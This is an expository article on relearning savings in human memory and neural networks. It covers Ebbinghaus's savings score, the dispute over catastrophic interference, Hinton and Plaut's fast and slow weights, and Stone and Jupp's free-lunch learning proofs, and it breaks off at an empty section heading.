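# Relearning savings: how neural networks regain forgotten knowledge faster than they first learned it

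## Faster relearning as a measure of forgotten knowledge

Relearning savings is the reduction in training needed to reach a set level of performance that comes from having learned the material before. Psychologists first measured it in people in the nineteenth century. In the 1980s, researchers began studying it in artificial neural networks, the kind of model behind today's language-generating AI systems. A network that once answered questions on a subject correctly can stop doing so after further training. Sometimes brief retraining restores the answers much sooner than a network new to the subject could learn them, so part of the earlier learning must have survived even though ordinary tests no longer detected it. In other cases, relearning takes about as long as the first learning did, which suggests that little of use was left.

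### Ebbinghaus and the saving score

Psychologists cannot directly observe an idea that never comes back to mind. In *Memory* (1885), the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus addressed this problem by learning the same material twice and comparing the work required. He carried out 163 double tests on himself in 1879 and 1880, most of them on eight series of 13 nonsense syllables each. He studied until he could recite a series twice without error, waited between twenty minutes and 31 days, and then studied it again to the same standard. When Murre and Dros repeated the experiment in 2015, learning a row of 13 syllables for the first time took 30 to 32 attempts on average, according to Crump Lab's *Memory I*.

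The saving score expresses the difference as a share of the original effort:

saving = (first-learning effort − relearning effort) / first-learning effort

Suppose a student needs 20 readings to learn a poem by heart. A year later she cannot recite a line of it, but she relearns it in 14 readings. Her savings score is (20 − 14) / 20 = 0.30, which means the earlier study saved her 30% of the original work. A score of 1 means she needs no relearning, and a score of 0 means the earlier study no longer helps. The score can fall below zero if something she learned in between interferes with relearning.

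Ebbinghaus found that his savings fell quickly at first and then very slowly. He saved 58% of the work after 19 minutes, about half after an hour, 33.7% after a day, about a quarter after six days, and still a fifth after a month. He fitted the decline with the formula b = 100k / ((log t)^c + k), where b is the percentage saved, t is the time in minutes, and k and c are constants that he set at 1.84 and 1.25. For 31 days it gives about 21%. He offered the formula only as shorthand for results from one subject, himself. The slow later decline is interesting because a recall test at that stage would have put his memory near zero.

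When Ebbinghaus calculated savings, he subtracted 85 seconds from the first-learning time. This was how long he took to recite the eight series twice, which even a perfect memory could not shorten. He also noticed that he learned more slowly in the evening than in the morning, so a series learned early and relearned late seemed more forgotten than it was. Relearning time measures memory only if the conditions of the two learnings are alike or the experimenter can correct for the difference.

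A harder problem is that anything that speeds up the second learning raises the score. Someone who has spent months memorising syllables may have become better at memorising. In 1971 the psychologist T. O. Nelson devised a method that controls for this. His subjects learned pairs of numbers and nouns and came back later for a recall test. He left some of the pairs they had missed unchanged and shuffled the others so that each number had a new noun. Because the same practised person studied both kinds of pair, and both used familiar numbers and nouns, any advantage for the unchanged pairs had to come from memory of the pairing itself. In 1978 Nelson used this method to show that people have savings even for pairs that they can neither recall nor recognise.

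That result may have been biased, because Nelson's subjects had learned the pairs by recalling them, which may have put the recognition test at a disadvantage. Groninger and Groninger (1980), in *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures*, reversed the bias by having 35 students learn 20 pairs to a recognition standard. Two to four weeks later, the students recalled fewer than 20% of the pairs and recognised only 12% to 16% of the rest. They then saw a list of unchanged and shuffled pairs once. Of the pairs they had neither recalled nor recognised, they now recalled 38.3% of the unchanged ones and 25.3% of the shuffled ones. With unlimited time to answer, the gap shrank from 13 points to 7, at the edge of statistical significance, so the effect is real but not large. Colin MacLeod made the same kind of comparison in 1988 and reported savings for pictures as well as words.

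Relearning may pick up what recall and recognition miss because those tests end in a right or wrong answer, so a memory has to reach some minimum strength before it counts. An association below that threshold scores the same as none. Further study adds to whatever strength is there, so an association already halfway to the threshold crosses it sooner. The Groningen data fit this account: for pairs that students had recognised but not recalled, presumably the stronger ones, the advantage was 32.7 points instead of 13. The Groningen researchers also suggested another mechanism. A student might have learned 49–MONEY by thinking of the gold rush of 1849, forgotten that link, and remembered it on seeing the pair again. In that case the memory was intact all along and only the way to it was missing. The savings score is the same under either account. It also does not depend on any awareness of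 having learned the material before, as MacLeod points out in *The Six R's of Remembering* (2013), so it can be used on a machine.

### How networks learn, and what disuse does to them

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each signal it receives by the weight of that connection, adds up the products and passes on a result. Everything the network has learned is stored in its weights, with thousands of facts sharing the same ones.

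Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent. The training program runs an example through the network and computes the loss, a number for how far the output is from the right one. It then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss for that weight

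The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment. Backpropagation is the standard procedure for finding all the slopes, working back from the output. One round of adjustments is called a step or update, and one pass through all the training examples is called an epoch. Researchers measure learning effort in steps, epochs, or the amount of training text.

A language model is a large network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, developers start with random weights and train the model on an enormous body of text, from which it learns grammar and most of its factual knowledge. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In continued pretraining, developers train the already trained model on next-token prediction again, using a large body of text. They may use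 filtered text, from which they have removed documents on a chosen subject. A model trained on a lot of chemistry in pretraining might then go through billions of words without any.

Disuse alone does not make a model forget chemistry, because a network with fixed weights computes the same function ten years after training as on the day training ended. The psychologist John McGeoch argued in 1932 that people forget because of what happens between learning and recall, not because of a memory's age, and MacLeod endorses this argument. This was a theory about human memory, but it also follows from how a network works. In networks, forgetting through disuse means losing performance on material that no longer appears in training *while training on other material continues*.

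Most of the damage comes from the updates on that other material. When a network has learned some patterns well, its weights sit at a low point w₀ of the error for those patterns. French and Chater (2002), in *Using Noise to Compute Error Surfaces in Connectionist Networks*, write the error close to that point as

E(w) ≈ E(w₀) + ½ (w − w₀)ᵀ H (w − w₀)

where w is the new set of weights and H is a table of curvatures, which records how steeply the error rises in each direction. At a low point the slope is zero, so only the curvature term remains. A move along a flat direction costs the old patterns almost nothing, while a move of the same length along a steep one can ruin them. Updates on new material go wherever the new error falls. With the old patterns gone from the training set, nothing steers the weights away from the steep directions.

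Noise in the updates can also erode what the network retains of material it no longer trains on. Each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so the estimate is always somewhat off. Later steps correct errors that harm performance on the current material, but not those that harm only the absent material, so the weights can drift. Weight decay has a steadier effect. Many training recipes shrink every weight by a tiny fraction at each step, and training on the current material doesn't rebuild a weight that served only the absent material. At a shrinkage of one part in 100,000 per step, such a weight would fall to about 37% of its original value after 100,000 steps.

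In unlearning, developers deliberately train a model to lose chosen knowledge, for instance by changing the weights to increase its error on certain texts. This can produce the same wrong answers as forgetting through disuse, which doesn't target the old knowledge, but the changes to the weights may be very different. A savings score measured after unlearning is therefore weak evidence about what a model keeps after long disuse, and vice versa.

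### The dispute over addition facts

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen brought forgetting in networks to wide attention in 1989 with a small arithmetic experiment. Their network had 28 input units, 50 units in a middle layer and 24 output units. Twelve input units coded the first digit, another twelve coded the second, and four coded the operation. The output units coded the tens and ones of the answer. Each digit switched on three neighbouring units, and digits that differ by one shared two of them, so the inputs for 1 + 5 and 2 + 5 were very similar.

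McCloskey and Cohen first taught a network the 17 addition facts that contain a one, until it had them all right, and then the 17 that contain a two. Its accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 57% after one run through the twos, and to 30% after two runs. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that it fell to 20% within five runs, 1% after five more, and zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first list, but gradually. McCloskey and Cohen called the network's rapid forgetting catastrophic interference and doubted that networks of this type could serve as models of human memory.

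Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, accepted the collapse but questioned what it meant. They built the same network, with 16 problems in each set so that the sets did not overlap, and trained it for 40 epochs on the ones and then 40 on the twos. They measured error as the squared difference between the network's output and the correct pattern, summed over the output units, and counted a problem as correct if the output was closer to the right answer than to any other. They reproduced the collapse on both measures. After one epoch of twos, the average error on the ones had risen from 0.038 to 0.734 and the number correct had dropped from 16 to 8.6. After five epochs, the number correct was 2.8.

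The network then trained for another 40 epochs on a mixed set of 30 problems, half of them the old ones problems and half threes problems, which it had never seen. At the start of this phase, it got 12.5% of the ones problems right, with an average error of 1.73. It got 86.3% right after three epochs and 97.5% after five, when the error had fallen to 0.11. On its face, this rapid recovery suggests that the network had retained its knowledge of the ones problems all along.

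Over the first five epochs, the network did about as well on the threes as on the ones, so the early improvement on the ones cannot be mainly memory of particular sums. By then the network had spent 80 epochs on addition, and much of what it had learned about the digit code and about adding would have helped with any new problem. Only over 25 epochs was there a difference, with reliably lower error and fewer mistakes on the ones. To check that threes are not simply harder, Hetherington and Seidenberg trained fresh networks on both sets from the beginning and found no significant difference. So there were savings for the ones, but they were smaller than the recovery from 12.5% to 97.5% suggests.

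They argued that if a network can recover old problems after a little practice, catastrophic forgetting depends on a training schedule that never allows that practice. They then tried a schedule closer to a school arithmetic course, which introduced new problems while phasing out older ones over five stages. The network still got 91% of the ones problems right 35 epochs after it had last practised them, with 2,730 trials on other problems in between.

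Savings became one of the two standard measures of forgetting in networks, along with error, and the two can give very different results. French and Chater trained networks on the voting records of 20 members of the US Congress, one after another, and compared ordinary training with a method designed to protect old learning. The protected networks' average error was only 0.05 lower, but they relearned a record in 16.9 epochs on average, compared with 30.8 for the ordinary networks. French and Chater reset the weights to the same final values before each record was relearned, so that relearning one could not affect the epoch count for the next.

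Later work also showed that forgotten knowledge does not always return quickly. French notes that some catastrophic forgetting is more severe than the kind Hetherington and Seidenberg found, and gives an example from rats. The rats learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8, then after 40 again, and they relearned the 40-second delay no faster than they had learned the 8-second one. Rats that had learned the two delays together could later switch between them quickly, so the speed of recovery depended on how the delays were first learned.

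How much a network knows beforehand also matters. *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* describes how Hetherington later trained networks on many similar items before the test began, and French reports that in highly regular domains this preparation made the interference disappear. Modern language models have had this kind of preparation on a vast scale, so numbers from a network with 50 middle units may not apply to them. Still, the 2024 review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* finds that deep networks tend to lose old abilities when they train on something new.

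### What to compare relearning with

A recovery curve plots performance on forgotten material against the amount of retraining. A single curve shows only that performance rises, so measuring savings requires a second curve for comparison. The savings are the horizontal distance between the two curves at a chosen level of performance. Three kinds of curve could serve as the comparison.

Ebbinghaus measured savings against the same learner's first learning. Hetherington and Seidenberg's figures allow a rough version of this calculation. Their network first took 15 epochs to bring its error on the ones addition problems down to 0.144, and five epochs of retraining took it below that, a saving of at least two thirds. But each retraining epoch had 30 problems, compared with 16 in the original training, so the number of problems shown fell from 240 to 150, a saving of about 0.38. Even that figure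 includes the benefit of everything the network had learned about addition in general. The comparison is even worse for a language model, because its first learning was scattered through months of pretraining, among unrelated text and at changing learning rates.

A trained model can be compared with a randomly initialised network that goes through exactly the same retraining. This comparison can overstate how much knowledge the trained model has retained, because the fresh network has to learn English before it can learn chemistry from English sentences. The trained model will therefore learn much faster even on a subject that neither has seen. The comparison can also understate retained knowledge, since long training may leave a network less able to learn new material than a fresh one.

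A never-exposed model is a comparison model trained in the same way but without the material from the start. It has the general skills and lacks only the subject in question, so its learning curve comes closest to isolating what earlier exposure contributed. However, it requires pretraining a second model. A substitute that takes less compute is to compare items within one network, as Hetherington and Seidenberg did with the threes and as Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, does with invented facts in a language model.

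The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured saving. Suppose a model regains a lost subject in 100 steps of retraining. Its saving is 0.90 if it first learned the subject in 1,000 steps, and 0.98 if the baseline is a randomly initialised network that needs 5,000. If the baseline is a model trained without the subject that needs 110 steps, the saving is about 0.09, because that model learns the subject almost as fast with no earlier exposure to it.

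## Fast and slow weights in the 1987 model of memory recovery

In the networks described so far, each connection has a single weight, so later learning changes the same weights that store earlier learning. In *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, Hinton and Plaut (1987) gave each connection two weights. The slow weight changes a little at each update and retains those changes. The fast weight changes more but continually shrinks towards zero, so it reflects only recent training. Each connection's effective weight is the sum of the two.

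Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, knew of growing evidence from biology that a single synapse can change at several speeds. Most modellers still gave each connection one weight and kept short-term memories in the activity of the units. Hinton and Plaut gave each connection two weights, one fast and one slow. They could then bring back a whole set of old associations by rehearsing a few, and afterwards let the newer associations return.

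### The update rules

Hinton and Plaut describe the rules in words. In symbols, for one connection with slow weight s and fast weight f, they are:

w(t) = s(t) + f(t)

Δs(t) = −εₛ g(t) + αₛ Δs(t − 1)

s(t + 1) = s(t) + Δs(t)

Δf(t) = −ε_f g(t) + α_f Δf(t − 1)

f(t + 1) = (1 − h) [f(t) + Δf(t)]

Here t counts the updates, and w is the effective weight, the one the network uses. g(t) is the slope, with respect to w, of the squared error summed over all the training pairs. Each ε is a learning rate, or step size. Each α is a momentum setting, the share of the previous change that carries over into the current one. h is the fraction by which the fast weight shrinks after every update.

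Both weights receive the same slope, because a small increase in either one raises w by the same amount. They behave differently only because their settings differ. Hinton and Plaut set h at 0.01, so a fast weight with no further training loses half its size in about 69 updates and 98% of it in 400.

This decay gradually moves knowledge from the fast weights to the slow ones. Early in training, the fast weights account for most of the reduction in error. As they shrink, a little of the error comes back, and each new correction changes both the fast and slow weights, but only the change to the slow weights lasts. Near the end of a long training run, the errors are so small that the fast weights decay faster than the corrections rebuild them, and they end up close to zero.

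### Learning, interference and rehearsal

The network in the simulation had 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units. Hinton and Plaut picked 100 input patterns at random from the 1,024 possible strings of ten zeros and ones, and paired each with a random output string. They trained the network on all 100 pairs for 1,300 sweeps, updating the weights once after each sweep, with a step size of 0.02 and momentum of 0.9. By then the network produced the correct output for every input, and the slow weights stored all of the learned associations.

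Next they trained the network on five new random pairs for 400 sweeps, without rehearsing the original 100. This was long enough for the new knowledge to move from the fast weights to the slow weights. The training worsened the network's performance on the old pairs.

They then retrained the network on 50 of the old pairs and tracked the average error of an output unit over 20 sweeps, on those 50 and on the 50 they had left out. In the early sweeps, the unrehearsed pairs improved almost as much as the rehearsed ones. The same thing happened when they rehearsed only 10 old pairs and tested the other 90.

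Each pair depends on many weights, and each weight affects many pairs. Suppose a connection's slow weight was s₀ after the original training and the five new pairs moved it by d, to s₀ + d. Rehearsing any of the old pairs tends to move the connection's total weight, the sum of its slow and fast weights, back towards s₀. The fast weight takes larger steps, so it makes most of this change and approaches −d. The total is then close to s₀ again, even though the slow weight has hardly moved.

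Hinton and Plaut compare this to sharpening a blurred photograph. Suppose you focus a camera on your computer screen and take a picture, and then a colleague changes the focus. If you photograph the same screen again without refocusing, you can compare the blurred picture with the sharp one and work out a correction that will also sharpen any other picture taken at that wrong focus. The rehearsed pairs correspond to the screen that you photographed twice.

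The experiment does not give a savings score, because Hinton and Plaut compared rehearsed pairs with unrehearsed ones rather than with pairs the network had never seen. But because all the pairs were random, rehearsing one gave no information about the right answer to another. The improvement on unrehearsed pairs therefore probably came from the first training.

### A connection in numbers

A single connection can show the cancellation. Suppose the original training left its slow weight at 0.80, which suits the old pairs, and the new pairs then moved it to 0.50. Rehearsing the old pairs pulls the effective weight w back towards 0.80, with a slope of w − 0.80. To keep the arithmetic short, let momentum be zero, the slow step size 0.02, the fast step size 0.2 and the decay 1%.

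At the first rehearsal update the gap is 0.30. The slow weight rises by 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006. The fast weight rises by 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06 and then shrinks by 1% to 0.059. The effective weight is now 0.565. Repeating the calculation gives these values:

| Stage | Slow weight | Fast weight | Effective weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| After the original learning | 0.800 | 0.000 | 0.800 |
| After the new learning | 0.500 | 0.000 | 0.500 |
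| After 1 rehearsal update | 0.506 | 0.059 | 0.565 |
| After 10 rehearsal updates | 0.526 | 0.240 | 0.766 |
| If rehearsal stops there, after 400 updates of decay alone | 0.526 | 0.004 | 0.530 |
| If rehearsal continues instead, to 800 updates | 0.664 | 0.130 | 0.794 |
| If rehearsal continues to 3,000 updates | 0.780 | 0.019 | 0.799 |

After ten updates, the connection has regained 0.266 of the 0.30 it had lost. The fast weight supplies 0.240 of that and the slow weight 0.026. If rehearsal stops, the fast part fades and the effective weight falls back almost to where the new learning had left it. The network then gets worse at the old pairs again and recovers on the new ones. Hinton and Plaut saw this as the main advantage of their design, since the network could use its old knowledge for a while without permanently losing anything newer.

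Recovery is permanent only to the extent that the slow weight moves, which takes far longer. In the example, the effective weight is nearly right after ten updates, but the slow weight takes about 800 updates to regain about half of what it lost. Someone who tested the network at both points would see nearly the same performance, and could find the difference only by waiting for the fast weights to decay.

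Rehearsing only the old pairs until they recover permanently makes the network forget the new ones, because by then the slow weight has returned to near 0.80, undoing the change that the new pairs needed. Rehearsing old and new pairs together would avoid this, provided that some setting of all the weights suits both.

### What one set of weights can do

Hinton and Plaut did not credit the fast weights with the recovery of the unrehearsed pairs, writing that their analysis applies just as well to a network that does all its relearning in slow weights. Stone and Jupp, in *Free-Lunch Learning*, later proved that such recovery follows from storing associations across shared weights. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) also describes this recovery in networks trained by ordinary gradient descent.

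Hinton and Plaut calculated how large the effect should be in a simple network with no hidden units, after random noise has disturbed its weights. The calculation does not involve fast weights. If each input is a random string of zeros and ones, a small correction for one old pair gives any other old pair, on average, a quarter of the benefit of being corrected directly. If 50 of 100 pairs are rehearsed, each unrehearsed pair gets 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 units of benefit. Each rehearsed pair gets one unit from its own correction and 49 × 0.25 from the others, for a total of 13.25. So at the start of retraining, an unrehearsed pair should improve about 94% as much as a rehearsed one. With 10 rehearsed pairs, the figure is 77%.

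How the inputs are coded matters much more. Two random strings of zeros and ones usually share some active units, so the corrections for each change some of the same weights in similar ways. If the inputs are +1 and −1, the agreements and disagreements largely cancel, and the expected benefit from one pair to another shrinks in proportion to the number of input units.

A small online re-run called *Fast weights with rehearsal* tests this. It has fast and slow weights, but uses 50 inputs of +1 or −1 and no hidden units. The network learned 20 pairs, then 20 others, and then rehearsed five of the first 20. Averaged over 30 runs, the share of correct output digits rose by 22 percentage points for the rehearsed pairs and by only 0.9 for the other 15. The page's explanation is that random patterns have no structure in common, but the 1987 patterns were random too. Hinton and Plaut's formula explains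 the result better. With 50 such inputs, rehearsing one pair should give another only about 2% of the direct benefit, and having two sets of weights did not make up for so small an effect.

The fast weights' large steps speed up relearning, but they would also speed up the first learning of a new pair, so this speedup does not count as savings. A network with one set of weights could also take larger steps, but it could not return to its newer knowledge afterwards just by letting the correction decay.

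Two speeds do produce savings by themselves in one situation, when the interfering training is short. *Learning in Temporally Structured Environments* (Jones, Scott and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a single connection that learns one target for 150 trials, the opposite target for five, and then the first target again. During the brief reversal, the fast weight makes most of the change while the slow weight stays near its old value, so the connection relearns the first target much faster than it first learned it. In the 1987 simulation, 400 sweeps on the new pairs had removed this protection.

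People seem to learn movements in a similar way. In *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006) had 14 people reach for a target while a robot arm pushed their hands sideways. Once they had learned to resist the push, the robot briefly pushed the other way, until this resistance had disappeared. It then held their hands on a straight path, so they made almost no errors to learn from. Within 10 to 20 trials they were again pressing against the original push, and the effect had mostly faded by trial 90. On each trial, the slow process in the best-fitting model corrected 2% of the error and kept 99.2% of what it had learned, while the fast process corrected 21% but kept only 59%.

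A model with a single stored value cannot behave like this. Once its output is back at zero, the value is zero too, and nothing remains of the first learning. A network with thousands of connections, each with a single weight, does not have this limit, because many different settings of the weights produce the same wrong answer, and some are much closer to the old solution than others.

### Later models with several learning speeds

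Hinton returned to fast weights almost thirty years later, for a different purpose. Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, added them to a recurrent network, one that reads a sequence step by step and carries its internal activity forward. Their update rule is

A(t) = λ A(t − 1) + η h(t) h(t)ᵀ

where A is the table of fast weights, h(t) is now the list of hidden-unit activities at step t, λ is the share of A that survives each step, and η sets how strongly the network stores the new activity. They mostly used λ = 0.95 and η = 0.5. No error signal enters the rule. It stores recent activity whether or not that activity was useful, and when a similar state comes up later, the fast weights bring back the earlier one in proportion to the similarity.

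In one task, the network read letters paired with digits and then had to give the digit for one of the letters. A network with fast weights and 20 recurrent units made 1.8% errors, compared with 60.8% for an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, of the same size. With 100 units, neither made any errors. So the fast weights gave the network extra capacity to store temporary information within one sequence, and the experiment did not involve recovering anything from earlier training.

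Jones and colleagues stayed closer to the 1987 model and extended it to any number of speeds. They split each weight into subweights ωᵢ that add up to it, each with its own learning rate αᵢ and retention rate γᵢ:

ωᵢ(t + 1) = γᵢ ωᵢ(t) − αᵢ g(t)

With two subweights, one of which does not decay, this method is nearly Hinton and Plaut's rule without momentum. It can use more because some parts of an environment change within minutes and others over years. Slow subweights suit what stays true for a long time or keeps coming back, and fast ones suit what is true only for now. In a test on handwritten digits, a refined version of the method had an error rate 1.4 percentage points lower than ordinary gradient descent with momentum when the digits came in random order, and 2.4 points lower when each digit became common and rare over both short and long periods. In *Human-like Learning in Temporally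 Structured Environments* (2024), Jones, Scott and Mozer later trained a deep network on tasks that recur at different rates and compared its forgetting with people's.

Some recent language model designs, such as the one in *Nested Learning* (2025), also update different parts at different speeds. An ordinary language model has one set of weights. Its attention layers give it a short-term memory by drawing on earlier tokens in the text, and *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026) calls the text of a prompt "fast" weights. But that memory lasts only as long as the text does, so it cannot retain knowledge of a forgotten subject through further training.

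The optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights, could also hold a second memory, though less obviously. Jones and colleagues proved that momentum is mathematically equivalent to adding a fast weight with a negative learning rate. At a typical momentum of 0.9, however, this fast weight fades within a few dozen updates. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) rules out the optimiser as the source of savings more directly. With the optimiser's running averages erased before retraining, networks still relearned many suppressed rules faster than randomly initialised ones did, unless the training in between had gone on too long. Savings in an ordinary language model therefore need an explanation that works with a single set of weights.

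## Why relearning some old items restores others

A network with one weight per connection can regain old items when it is retrained only on others. All its items depend on the same weights, so damage to those weights affects every item, and retraining on a few items repairs part of the damage to the rest. In 2007, Stone and Jupp proved this for the simplest kind of network and named the effect free-lunch learning. A year later they proved that the effect can reverse. If the network forgot because all its weights shrank towards zero, retraining on some items makes the network worse at the others.

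### Deriving the effect

The network in the proof has n input units connected directly to one output unit, so it has n weights. An item is a list of n input numbers, x, and a target answer, d. The network is linear because its output is the weighted sum w · x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. It first learns n₁ + n₂ items and later retrains on n₂ of them, leaving the other n₁ unrehearsed. As long as n₁ + n₂ is no larger than n, some setting of the weights, w₀, gets every item right.

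Forgetting moves the weights from w₀ to w₀ + v. The displacement v is random, with every direction equally likely. Since w₀ · x equals d, the error on an item is v · x.

Gradient descent on one item moves the weights along that item's input x, because the slope of its squared error is 2(w · x − d)x. Retraining on n₂ items can therefore move the weights only in directions that combine those n₂ inputs. Mathematicians call the set of all such combinations the span of the inputs. Let P be the matrix that keeps the part of a vector inside the span and discards the rest. Retraining stops when the retrained items have no error left, which happens when the part of v inside the span has gone. The part at right angles to the span never affected those items, so it stays. Retraining therefore changes the displacement from v to

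v − Pv = (I − P)v

where I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged.

For an unrehearsed item with input x, the squared error is (v · x)² before retraining and ((I − P)v · x)² after it. A random direction in n dimensions has, on average, 1/n of its squared length along any given line. Averaging over all directions of v gives

expected error before = |v|² |x|² / n

expected error after = |v|² (|x|² − |Px|²) / n

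where |x| is the length of x. The expected error falls by the fraction |Px|² / |x|², the share of the item's squared length that lies inside the span of the retrained inputs. This holds for any inputs, so on average retraining cannot make an unrehearsed item worse. If the inputs are random as well, the span covers n₂ of the n dimensions and contains on average n₂/n of the squared length of any other input. The expected fall is then the number of retrained items divided by the number of weights.

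Retraining improves unrehearsed items on average, but it can make an individual item worse. Suppose a network has two weights, the retrained input is (1, 0) and the unrehearsed input is (0.6, 0.8). Retraining removes the first component of the displacement v and leaves the second. If v is (0.5, 0.5), the error on the unrehearsed item drops from 0.7 to 0.4. If v is (0.5, −0.5), the error grows from −0.1 to −0.4, because the two components had almost cancelled and retraining removed only one of them. Averaged over the two cases, the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.16, a drop of 36%, which is the square of 0.6. For two weights and random items, Stone and Jupp put the chance of an improvement at 0.68.

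### A network with 100 weights

Suppose a network with 100 weights learns 100 random items, forgets, and retrains on 40 of them. The input numbers come from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so |x|² averages 100, and the displacement has length 1. Before retraining, each unrehearsed item has an expected squared error of 1 × 100/100 = 1. Retraining removes 40/100 of this, leaving 0.6. The typical size of an error, which is the square root of the expected squared error, falls by 23%.

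Stone and Jupp's second theorem gives the expected improvement per unrehearsed item as

(n₂ / n²) × E|x|² × E|v|²

where E means the average. Here it comes to 40/10,000 × 100 × 1 = 0.40, the same result. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a network with 100 weights retrained on half of its 100 items, and the average improvement was about 0.5, as the formula requires. Networks with two weights had the same average, but the results varied far more from run to run.

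Their first theorem shows that an improvement is always more likely than not, and their third gives a minimum for its probability. For 100 weights, 40 retrained items and 60 unrehearsed ones, the published formula gives a minimum of 0.889. One step of the proof uses 2I − P where it should use (2I − P)², and correcting this lowers the minimum to 0.838. Both figures are conservative because they don't depend on the shape of the distribution. Total error on the 60 items falls by 24 on average, with a standard deviation of just under 10, so it would rise only rarely. In larger networks with the same proportions, the probability of an improvement approaches 1.

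Relearning some items restores the others less when a network has spare weights. If a network with 100 weights retrains on 90 of its 100 items, this removes 90% of the squared error on the other ten. With 1,000 weights and the same items, it removes only 9%, because the 90 inputs span a much smaller part of the weight space. Stone and Jupp suggest that pruning unused connections would therefore increase recovery.

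In this linear network, the improvement on the unrehearsed items also lasts. The network has enough weights to fit all the items at once, so retraining never has to undo the gain. In earlier work, including the 1987 simulation, recovery was usually small and faded as retraining went on.

### When weights shrink instead

*Falling towards Forgetfulness* (Stone and Jupp, 2008) keeps the same network and retraining but changes how the network forgets. Every weight shrinks by the same factor r, so w₀ becomes rw₀ and the output for each learned item shrinks from d to rd. If r is 0.5, every output is half as large as it should be.

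Each answer has two parts. The part of the original weights inside the span of the retrained inputs, Pw₀, contributes an amount e = Pw₀ · x to the answer for an unrehearsed item. The remaining weights contribute d − e, because the total has to be d. Shrinking multiplies both contributions by r. Retraining then restores the first to full strength and leaves the second as it was, so the output becomes

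e + r(d − e) = rd + (1 − r)e

The extra term (1 − r)e causes the harm. Pw₀ is the shortest set of weights that gets the retrained items right, so it depends only on those items. When the items are random, e is unrelated to d and is as likely to push the answer the wrong way as the right way. The squared error goes from (1 − r)²d² to (1 − r)²(d − e)². Since the product of d and e averages zero, the squared error rises on average by (1 − r)²e².

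For example, let d be 1 and r be 0.5, so shrinking leaves an output of 0.5 and a squared error of 0.25. If e is 0.6, retraining on the other items raises the output to 0.8 and cuts the squared error to 0.04. If e is −0.6, the output drops to 0.2 and the squared error rises to 0.64. The average of the two errors is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 before retraining.

With 100 weights, 40 retrained items, and inputs and targets drawn from a bell curve, e² averages 40/59, or about 0.68, while d² averages 1. Retraining therefore raises the expected squared error on the unrehearsed items by about 68%, however far the weights have shrunk. By Stone and Jupp's limit, the chance that retraining does no overall harm to the 60 unrehearsed items is at most 0.21. In their simulations, with 50 retrained and 50 unrehearsed items, the harm grew with the square of the fraction of weight lost, in line with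 the formula.

The two results have opposite signs because the weights inside and outside the span have to balance. In the trained network, the weights outside the span correct whatever the weights inside it add to an unrehearsed answer. A random displacement adds unrelated errors to both parts, so removing one set by retraining usually helps. Uniform shrinking reduces both parts by the same proportion, so every answer is too small but otherwise correct. A linear network that chose the largest of several outputs would still choose correctly. Retraining on some items then restores one part to full strength but leaves the other too small to correct it fully. Jupp's *Forgetting facts* (University of St Andrews) attributes the difference to how the network forgot, since the retraining is the same in both cases.

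Forgetting caused by new learning falls between these two cases. In a linear network, training on new items removes the part of the old weights that lies in the span of the new inputs and replaces it with what the new items need. The removal resembles shrinking, and the replacement resembles a random displacement. Neither theorem shows whether retraining would then help or harm the unrehearsed items.

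### Recovery and generalisation

A network might also improve on unrehearsed items because retraining on the other items taught it something that applies to both. In *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998), Atkins and Murre criticised earlier explanations for not separating these possibilities well enough. They called improvement *recovery* if it depends on the original learning and *generalisation* if it would occur without it. Only recovery is evidence that some of the old knowledge survived.

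A linear network that has learned nothing has all its weights at zero, which is also what complete shrinking (r = 0) would leave, so the same formulas cover both the untrained network and the shrunken one. The table gives the expected squared error on an unrehearsed item in the example with 100 weights.

| State before training on 40 items | Error before | Error after |
|---|---:|---:|
| Learned all 100 items, then random displacement of length 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
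| Learned all 100 items, then all weights halved | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Never trained, all weights zero | 1.00 | 1.68 |

The untrained network gets worse on the 60 items it hasn't studied, because learning 40 random answers leads it to give random answers for the others. Generalisation therefore cannot explain any of the 40% improvement in the first row.

Generalisation becomes the main cause of the improvement when a common rule connects the items and the retrained and unrehearsed sets each contain at least as many items as the network has weights. Either set is then enough to fix all the weights, and if both follow the rule, they lead to nearly the same weights. Stone and Jupp analyse this case and find that a badly damaged network always improves on one set when it trains on the other, even if it never learned either. A language model that relearns some French sentences and improves on others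 may also be generalising. Researchers can check whether it is generalising or recovering old knowledge by comparing it with a model never exposed to the material, or by using facts that cannot be worked out from one another.

Atkins and Murre looked for recovery in nonlinear networks with a layer of hidden units, and found it without any generalisation. They also measured how similar the full set of weights was at different stages. When they changed the conditions of learning, the amount of recovery varied with how far the weights moved back towards the values they had after the original learning. This supports the explanation in Stone and Jupp's proof, in which retraining moves the weights closer to w₀.

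They did not find recovery without generalisation in networks that lacked hidden units. Different conditions may explain why this result seems to conflict with the later proof, which concerns the same kind of network. The proof depends on a random displacement and on many small details, such as how the inputs are coded. With zeros and ones, for instance, training on some items affects the others even in a new network.

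### Training on unrelated material

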